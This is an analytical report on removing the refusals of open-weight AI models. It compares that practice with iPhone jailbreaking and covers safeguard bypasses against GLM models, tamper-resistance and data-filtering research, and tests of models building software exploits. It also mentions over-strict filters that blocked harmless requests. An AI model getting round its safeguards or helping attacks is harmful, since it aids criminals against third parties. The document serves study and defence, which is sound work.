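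In June 2026 a US government order briefly closed an official route. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which was on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which was for vetted partners and had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

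The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that within days 54 security professionals had signed an open letter calling it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without good reason.

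The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic admitted would block more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions.

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the restriction began. It was less capable than Fable 5, but anyone could download it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

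*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers. It measured traffic on the model-rental service OpenRouter in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of the restriction. The post puts GLM's share at zero before the new model and 6.7 per cent afterwards.

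The starting figure of zero is wrong. In the post's own daily data, an older model, GLM-5.1, processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would have been between 1 and 2 per cent of the total. In the weekly data, the Chinese company MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points over the same fortnight, more than Anthropic did, although nobody had restricted MiniMax's models.

The volumes limit how much of GLM's growth could have come from Anthropic. Total weekly traffic rose from 29 trillion tokens to 32 trillion. Had Anthropic kept its earlier share, it would have carried about 1 trillion more than it did:

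20.7% × 32 trillion − 5.63 trillion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

GLM's weekly traffic grew by roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. Even if all of Anthropic's missing tokens had gone to GLM, they would account for little more than half of that growth.

The timing suggests that the new model's launch drove the rise in traffic more than the restriction did. GLM-5.1 was available throughout, but its traffic stayed below normal on the weekend after Fable 5 disappeared and on the following Monday. It jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Price probably mattered too, since GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

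Customers also had less reason to leave than the headlines implied. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many businesses to come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models remained available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The episode shows that developers will quickly take up a capable open-weight model, and it is consistent with some of them using GLM-5.2 instead of Fable 5. It does not test premise 3, because OpenRouter's figures record which model a customer rented but not whether anyone removed its refusals or wanted to. A test would need counts of modified models before and after a vendor opened an approved route to the same abilities.

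### A model that needs no modification

When the first iPhone came out, no rival sold an equivalent phone without its restrictions. Android phones later came closest, but switching meant buying a new phone. Someone whose AI model refuses a request can download another company's model the same day, and if that model refuses very little, they have little reason to modify it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its test tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays these results from TechCrunch.

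GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but it does refuse some other requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called its safeguards mixed. The model helped with developing exploits, as SaferAI had found, but refused some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. CAISI also found that the model may be harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

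Z.ai was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. It gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. After that, everyone else could get the same model without applying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

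The safeguards that Z.ai added were weak, at least in tests by Anthropic, a competitor. In Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The direction of this finding agrees with what SaferAI and CAISI reported about the previous version.

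A permissive model makes counts of modified models a less reliable measure of demand. If a thousand people stop using modified models for security work and download GLM-5.3 instead, interest may appear to have fallen, although they are doing the same work. A permissive model also weakens the vetted-access programmes, because applicants must provide identity documents and let their data be retained to get abilities that anyone can get from a slightly less capable model.

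Some people may still modify a permissive model for other reasons. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted in The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese model could therefore help with an exploit but avoid a question about a politician.

### Who remains outside the approved channel

An approved channel should draw away people with acceptable purposes first, because those are the people a vendor will admit. Suppose that 100 people want a refusal removed, 90 for purposes the vendor would approve and 10 for purposes it never would. If the programme satisfies 60 of the 90, 40 people are left, and the share with unacceptable purposes rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Modification could therefore become rarer and look more sinister even though the number of dangerous users stays the same.

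The phone evidence for such a selection effect, in which honest owners give up jailbreaking and pirates continue, is weak. Pinch Media found that 38 per cent of jailbroken phones had run a pirated app, but this is a single measurement from 15 months after the App Store opened, so it cannot show whether the share of pirates was rising. Much of the demand for pirated apps also arose because the store supplied apps to pirate.

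The closest data for AI models come from 10a Labs, which classified public applications built on modified models and labelled a quarter of the applications malicious. Its data end in early March 2026, a month before OpenAI announced the expansion of its programme to thousands of people. If a repeat of the study using the same method found a larger malicious share and fewer new applications of other kinds, that would support the selection effect but not prove it, because permissive models such as GLM-5.3 arrived in the same months and may have drawn away both malicious and other users.

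The effect may also be smaller than the example suggests, because the programmes favour established organisations in supported regions that are willing to share their data. A freelance tester, a new firm or an engineer who will not send a passport scan may have legitimate work to do and still not get access.

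## Whether a removed restriction can be restored

Apple could still reach many of the owners who stayed outside its approved channel, because it supplied their phones' software updates. The developer of a downloaded model cannot patch or withdraw the copy on somebody's disk, or see what the owner does with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and stopped offering the old one, but anyone who already had the old one could have kept using and sharing it.

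AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this loss of control as permanent, but says it also benefits users by giving them a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 did not have that assurance.

### Removing a restriction and keeping it removed

Nobody could jailbreak an iPhone until someone found a flaw in Apple's software. A downloaded model has no comparable barrier, because anyone with the file can change every number in it.

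Apple's fixes also made old methods obsolete, so the hackers had to keep finding new flaws. Automated removal of refusals, by contrast, works across model families, and 10a Labs found one producer who had applied it to 72 families in 79 days. A developer can train its next model differently, but that doesn't change the models it has already published.

The best evidence that Apple's updates removed jailbreaks is that the jailbroken share of devices fell immediately from about 12 per cent to 6 after each firmware release. Sales of new phones cannot explain much of such a sudden fall, since they would have had to double the number of devices in use. About half of the jailbroken devices must therefore have lost their jailbreak. People updated to get new features, so Apple restored its restrictions largely with the owners' cooperation.

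The effect was temporary, because owners jailbroke again before the next release. In September 2011 The Next Web reported that two groups were close to jailbreaking iOS 5, which Apple had not yet released. Freeman had also made it easier to start again by letting customers move their Cydia purchases between devices.

iPhone owners who wanted to keep a jailbreak had to skip the update. Users of a modified model don't face this choice, because the developer doesn't update downloaded copies. The nearest equivalent to an update is a newer model with better abilities, but a user can keep both, using the new one for ordinary work and the old one for requests the new one refuses. An iPhone owner couldn't do this with one phone, because it ran only one version of the software at a time.

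### A phone sold with its keys published

To see how much of the iPhone's history depended on updates, suppose Apple had sold a phone that ran only signed programs, but had printed its signing key on the box and never issued an update. A signing key is the secret number Apple uses to mark a program as approved. Anyone with the key could produce the same mark, and the phone would run their programs too.

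The signature check would still run on every phone and stop owners who did nothing about it from running unsigned software, but nobody would need to find a flaw to get past it. Once someone wrote a convenient signing program, every owner could use it permanently, because Apple could not replace the key without an update. Apple could put a new key in its next phone, but that would not change the phones it had already sold.

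Open-weight AI resembles this imaginary phone much more than it resembles the real iPhone. In both cases, the restriction works by default, the product comes with the means of changing it, and any correction has to wait for the next product. But a program signed with the published key would run exactly as its author intended, while a modified model may keep some of its refusals or lose some of its abilities. Copying is also easier for models, since each owner of the phone would still have to install something.

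The 12 per cent figure may also not be an upper limit. Apple's new firmware interrupted each recovery in the jailbroken share at that level, possibly before demand ran out. On the imaginary phone, which receives no updates, the share might have kept rising, but nobody knows how far because Apple never sold such a phone.

### A model locked inside a device

Suppose a developer supplies a model only inside a device it sells. The weights are encrypted, and the processor, which has the key built in, decrypts them only in a sealed-off area that the owner's programs cannot read. The owner can use the model as often as they like but cannot copy it or change its weights.

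Much of the technology already exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes processors that have keys fused into the hardware and encrypt any data leaving the chip. Someone elsewhere can also check that such a processor is genuine and running the expected code. On one generation of Nvidia processors, this protection reduces performance by less than 7 per cent for most requests, and by almost nothing for larger models, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using similar hardware to tie licensed weights to a single device, so that a customer could not transfer them to another.

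Modifying this model would be much more like jailbreaking an iPhone. The owner would need to exploit a flaw in the device, and the vendor could fix the flaw with an update. Since the device can prove which software it is running, the vendor could also reserve new models for devices that had installed the update. Like iPhone owners, these owners would then have to choose between keeping their modification and getting the latest improvements.

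| | iPhone with updates | Phone with published key | Open-weight model | Model locked in a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must find first | A flaw | Nothing | No flaw, only a method that works | A flaw |
| Does each new version need a new method? | Often | No | Rarely | Often |
| Can the vendor undo the change? | Yes, if the owner updates | No | No | Yes, unless the weights have leaked |
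| What the user gives up by keeping the change | New features and security fixes | Nothing | Nothing on that copy | New models and security fixes |

The main remaining difference from the iPhone is that the model's weights could leak. Each iPhone needed its own jailbreak, but if one skilled attacker extracted the weights from one device, they would become an ordinary file that anyone could copy and the vendor could not update. To prevent this, the vendor's protection would have to work on every device it ever sold.

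Existing designs do not guarantee that much. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of a model and keeps the restoration keys in protected hardware, but it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or leaked keys. It aims for practical resistance and offers no cryptographic guarantee. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that makes a model useless to someone who only copies the file. But authorised users decrypt it with ordinary software, so the usable weights are presumably in their computers' memory while the model runs.

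Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications, because it needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may be unable to afford. They also discuss two alternatives. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and the user's computer has to contact the server for every piece of text it generates. The developer could instead publish a model that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, but current methods can handle tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

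None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. A developer could regain much of the control that Apple had, but only by denying users the independence they download open-weight models to get.

### Holding a model back and taking it down

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control before it publishes the weights. Z.ai's security partners could test GLM-5.3 only in controlled environments, according to Axios, and during that testing Z.ai could still have changed the model or cancelled its release. Casper and colleagues favour this kind of gradual release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still act on them.

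A delay also gives other people time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had several months before an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared. Apple needed such preparation less because it could fix the iPhone's flaws after someone had exploited them.

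Once the weights are public, the websites that host them have more influence than the developer. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (published by the news site Transformer on 11 November) that other modified models by the same person were still available, along with models that other people had advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

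The policy's wording may explain some of the inconsistency. A model without refusals may well write malicious code for anyone who asks, but its maker may have intended it for fiction or security research. A rule about what a model is designed for mostly catches people who advertise a forbidden purpose, and they may be able to avoid it by rewriting the description. A ban on every modified model would be easier to apply consistently, but it would also affect penetration testers and novelists.

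Enforcement would be difficult under either rule. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as modified in July 2026, and its staff would have to run each one and test its answers, because they cannot judge a model by reading its weights. Casper and colleagues say that platforms already struggle to find models that break their rules, and that nobody has the infrastructure to evaluate thousands of models thoroughly.

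Copies also limit the effect of a takedown, because removing the original leaves repackaged versions in other accounts and on other sites. Since 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. It had published 936 copies, about 11 per cent of the total. It is unclear whether the owner or Hugging Face removed them, or how many of the same models are still available elsewhere.

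Takedowns might nevertheless reduce use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. The 10a Labs data on applications support this distinction. One family of modified models powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because a popular library of packaged models included it by default. Only 14 per cent had instructions that included downloading directly from Hugging Face. If the library dropped that family, developers could still find it, but some would probably use whatever replaced it.

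A hosting platform has some of Apple's power to make modification less convenient, but it cannot delete a model from a private computer the way Apple's September 2007 update deleted programs from phones.

### Training refusals to withstand modification

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make its refusals harder to remove. Researchers usually measure the model's resistance by how many training steps it takes to undo the safeguard. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights.

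Published figures for how much retraining a defence can withstand are often too optimistic. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose a defence commonly report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently.

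Different teams had also used different tests, so their claims were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of modification, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and modification. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama with special defences. A scoring system rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

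At least one kind of modification worked on every model, including the five with special defences. Each model's worst-case score was above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues counted a modification only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models appeared dangerous because they had stopped refusing, but they had lost so much ability that they might have been of little practical help.

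These are the worst cases from many attempts, and most people who tried to modify a model would do less well. They still matter because one person can upload the best result for others to use. Apple could fix a flaw once a jailbreak became public, but the developer of a published model can apply what it learns only to its next model.

Testing before release therefore matters more. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before releasing it. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but someone deciding whether to host or use their models has no way to know.

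### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A trained refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge. They filtered out documents about areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model.

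O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of the test, and they were not clearly worse at other subjects. The team next tried to teach them the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best existing defences. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival defence that the team had applied after training.

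*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a later study, suggests that filtering might work even better in larger models. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

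Rathi and Radford also tested the objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did.

If developers filter a subject out of a model's training data, the model may still answer questions about it badly after a user removes its refusals. The user then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is more like adding a function than removing a restriction. Similarly, jailbreaking the first iPhone could not give it a front camera, because Apple had not built one in.

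Sometimes the missing material is easy to supply. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. The defence the team applied after training could block this, but none of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. The model could still save them time, or explain a paper they would not otherwise understand.

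Ten thousand steps is also a modest amount of training. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless collection of texts and tests they used cost its makers more than $200,000 to build, but nobody knows how much material a real attacker would need.

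Filtering training data works better for removing specialised knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. A model needs no rare facts to write an insult, a sexual story or a script for a scam call, so removing a few subjects from its training would not stop it. In studies that filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

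Filtering can also deprive legitimate users of knowledge. The nurse who wants a safe dose would get little help from Rathi and Radford's filtered models, even if their refusals were removed. A developer would want to filter out a much narrower subject than medicine, but Casper and colleagues report that filtering has been less successful for niche scientific topics than for whole fields.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in the models people use. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were much weaker than leading ones of a similar size, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on the test instead of lowering them.

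Commercial practice appears less ambitious than the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal information from a new model's training data, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for the future. Even if every developer adopted such filters, the models that people have already downloaded would not change.

### What still limits modification

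The lack of updates does not mean that everyone will use modified models. The most capable open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. A model compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is already a strong compression, needs roughly this much memory for its weights alone:

8 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

320 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 160 gigabytes

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

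The first fits on a laptop, as do many of the models that people modify. The second is the size of GLM-5.3, which needs a very expensive workstation or several data-centre processors. The third is the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). Few people could run it at home, even if its refusals were removed.

Hardware requirements mainly restrict individuals who want to run a model privately. They are a weaker limit on people who are willing to rent hardware or use a service that someone else runs. A criminal group or a company could afford to run a model that a curious student could not, so these requirements exclude many casual users but not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

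Modified models can also be worse than the originals. Some still refuse many requests, and others lose abilities that the user wanted. But a careful modification can avoid both faults. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set after researchers had removed its restrictions.

New releases also give developers a short advantage, because anyone who wants the best available model has to use the original until a modified version appears. For a popular model, the wait may be brief. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026, and a modified version appeared within about five weeks at most, since Hugging Face had taken one down by early October.

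Inertia may be a stronger limit than any of these. Many users never encounter a refusal that bothers them, and those who do can rephrase the request or try another model. On the iPhone, inertia also helped Apple restore its restrictions, because owners who accepted each update lost their jailbreak. But someone who has installed a modified model and does nothing more will keep using it.

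## Who is harmed when a restriction is removed

People can keep modified models indefinitely, but this matters much less if the models harm only the people who chose to use them. The prediction that removing restrictions will be harmless rests on that assumption. The history of jailbreaking fits it only roughly, because people other than the phones' owners also lost something.

### Who paid for jailbroken iPhones

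The most visible harm was to phone owners. Apple's September 2007 update erased their unofficial programs and left some phones unusable. Apple had warned that any modification voided the warranty, but it later said in written answers to the Copyright Office that it still repaired hardware faults on jailbroken phones if the jailbreak had not caused them (Apple, 2009).

Apple and AT&T spent money finding out whether jailbreaks had caused their customers' problems. An iPhone could not report that somebody had modified its software, and owners who called for help often did not suspect the jailbreak or did not mention it. Apple said that jailbroken phones caused its most frequently reported iPhone bug, with millions of crash reports, but it did not put a dollar figure on its costs. AT&T also spent time on faults that had nothing to do with its network.

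Apple also said that owners had jailbroken less than 1 per cent of phones, which is hard to believe. The Next Web's figures imply that about 40 million people owned an iPhone or iPod Touch in August 2009, so 1 per cent would be 400,000. Freeman had counted 1.6 million devices with Cydia earlier that year. Some of these were iPods, which Apple may have left out, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference. A low figure suited Apple, which was arguing that an exemption would let a small problem grow.

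Developers lost sales to piracy, but nobody knows how many, because many pirates would probably not have paid anyway. AT&T lost contracts when people bought iPhones to unlock. Tim Cook guessed that people had bought 250,000 for this purpose by October 2007, but some of them were Europeans who could not have used AT&T at home, so not every phone was a lost contract. When an American owner chose another carrier, that carrier gained the business.

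Jailbreaking also exposed owners to attack. In November 2009 a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another, spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote-login program and never changed its default password. It replaced the phone's wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. A more harmful worm later that month was built to capture the logins of a Dutch bank's customers. Neither could infect an unmodified iPhone, so the victims were people who had jailbroken their own phones, although many of them probably didn't know about the password.

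### Apple's warning about the phone network

In June 2009 the Copyright Office asked Apple whether jailbreaking could affect AT&T's services. Apple replied that it could endanger the network itself by making it much easier to alter the software on the baseband processor, the part of the phone that communicates with the carrier's towers.

Apple warned that someone with a jailbroken iPhone might disguise the phone's identity and make anonymous calls, which Apple thought would appeal to drug dealers, or avoid paying for calls. If several phones with the same identity connected to one tower, the tower might disconnect them all. At worst, a hacker in another country might send commands that crashed a tower's software and stopped it from handling any calls. Apple compared this to getting inside a company's firewall, "to potentially catastrophic result".

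No jailbroken iPhone is known to have disabled a cell tower. Apple's forecast of such harm had a reasonable test, because jailbreaking spread as the company had feared. Cydia's weekly users had grown about sevenfold by April 2011.

One reason may be that such an attack took more than a jailbreak. The hacker also had to alter the baseband software, find a weakness in the tower and want to exploit it. Unlocking programs had been changing baseband software since 2007, but their users only wanted to use a different carrier. Anyone skilled enough to crash a tower from a phone could presumably have used other radio equipment, so a locked iPhone would not have stopped them.

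Apple's answers listed 13 kinds of harm, including crashes and piracy, which were already happening, and malware, which arrived in the form of worms before the end of the year. Apple was right about harm to jailbreakers and developers but apparently wrong about the danger to everyone else on the network.

Apple had a commercial interest in all of these warnings, so the evidence behind each one was a better guide to its accuracy than Apple's motive. Apple had crash reports from jailbroken phones, but it cited no test or incident showing that a jailbroken phone could crash a cell tower. AI companies also have commercial reasons to warn about models that people can download for free, and their warnings should be judged by the evidence too.

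### What open-weight models can do to other people's computers

A modified AI model can harm its user, for example by giving the wrong drug dose or encouraging a dangerous plan. The closest equivalent in jailbreaking is a phone that stops working, although a user in distress may not have weighed the risk as a phone owner could. A modified model can also harm other people through fraud, abusive sexual material, attacks on computers and help with weapons. Researchers have the best measurements for computer attacks.

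In July 2026 AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI then matched the open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Gap | Cost per task, open and closed | Cost of one long simulated attack, open and closed |
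|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The closed-model costs in the table are for the Claude models. AISI calculated the cost per task from the developers' advertised prices, using only tasks that both models solved every time.

The long attacks took place on simulated company networks. One network had about 20 computers and required 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out. AISI estimated an overall gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

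The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so an attack that worked there might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task, but refusals hardly affected the results, and the testers did not need to modify either model.

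AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would catch up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close within about five months. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the tests that Anthropic published in September. In one, the models had to build complete attacks on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

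In the other test, which used 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, although the conclusion rests on a handful of successes.

A success rate of 12 per cent may sound low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 72 per cent of the time:

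1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Repetition probably helps less than this in practice, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

Attacks on known flaws mainly harm people who have not installed the fix. Firefox users have to wait for some fixes that are already public. Firefox's code is open, so anyone can read a security fix before the next version reaches users, and may be able to work out the flaw from it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Apple's firmware updates could end a jailbreak, but publishing a Firefox fix can help attackers until the update reaches users.

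GLM-5.3 can also find flaws that nobody has reported. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher who ran it on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several such flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was all done on isolated test systems. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files.

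### What criminals are known to have done

Surveys of criminal use have mostly counted the services available. Lin and colleagues found 52 commercial web applications that ran on models without adequate safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. Much of the role-play may have been legal fiction for adults, but the study also found role-play involving child sexual abuse.

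Lin and colleagues also examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models. Twenty promoted applications, and in most of the others, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the paid criminal services. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who did not name theirs. The listings also show only what people advertised or recommended, not victims or losses.

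Axios reported in June 2026 that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's restrictions. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said the model could help attackers adapt to each network they broke into, as a skilled human would.

The best-documented recent case involved closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files. Many of the hacker's instructions were vague, and Claude often supplied the technical steps. The two models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions.

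No comparable investigation has traced a series of break-ins to a modified model, and no one appears to have published an estimate of how much money such models have cost victims or how many victims there are. Michigan Public called the evidence about their use anecdotal, and none of its examples establishes that a modified model led to an attack or a fraud. The lack of traced cases could also be because investigators may rarely be able to trace them. Even the hacker in Addis Ababa could be identified only through carelessness.

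The release of GLM-5.3 provides a rough test of predictions about widespread damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin expected "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic itself warned of possibly severe consequences if such abilities spread. By early autumn anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that even a leak of Mythos would have accelerated existing crime without producing a new level of risk.

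Lambert was less confident by 30 October. That month had brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. None of this shows that criminals used an open-weight model, let alone a modified one. Defenders also find and disclose flaws, and thieves robbed cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed. But the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only about two months, much less time than people had to see whether jailbroken iPhones would disable cell towers.

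### What a modified model adds

The hacker in Addis Ababa would have caused the same damage even if nobody had ever modified an AI model, so that damage does not count towards the marginal risk of modified models, which is the harm they add.

The risk added by a modified copy of GLM-5.3 depends on what it is compared with. The copy may add a great deal of risk compared with Z.ai keeping the model private, since Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking abilities available to malicious people. It adds much less compared with the model Z.ai published, because simple techniques already get past most of that model's refusals. Most of the added hacking risk therefore comes from the release of a capable, permissive model, which modification makes somewhat easier to use.

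Removing a model's refusals adds more risk when the original model refuses reliably, but the effect also depends on what other models are available. If a careful developer publishes a model that refuses to write attacks, removing its refusals adds little risk as long as GLM-5.3 is just as capable and easier to get, but would add more if the developer's model were the best one available.

Some people conclude that modified models barely matter, because determined attackers already have what they need. Governments have skilled hackers and their own tools, and criminal groups can buy software or try to trick a closed model. Uren argues that trying to keep dangerous models from such attackers is "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments improved the security of the computers under attack. Uren thought at the time that open-weight models could speed up an expert's work but could not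 run a whole attack on request.

The usual reply is that easy availability changes who can act. An expert may save only a few hours, but someone with little skill may be able to attempt an attack they couldn't before. The case Uren describes also supports this reply, because the hacker had limited skill and still got into 14 companies. Uren thinks the same person could now get the same help from a model on a home computer.

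A closed model's vendor can at least act against a criminal customer. The vendors in that case evidently did too little, but they could improve. If they do, closed models will become less useful to criminals, so even unchanged open-weight models will add more risk than before.

Even if each new model adds little risk compared with the one released a month earlier, the models together could make attacks much easier over two years. Someone deciding whether to publish a model can reasonably consider what that model adds, but a government planning its defences needs to know the total increase in risk.

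Open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at the company, and security researchers told Michigan Public that defenders with the best closed models might still be ahead of attackers with open ones. According to Michigan Public, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models. That delay gives defenders time to fix flaws if they have access to the better models and use them.

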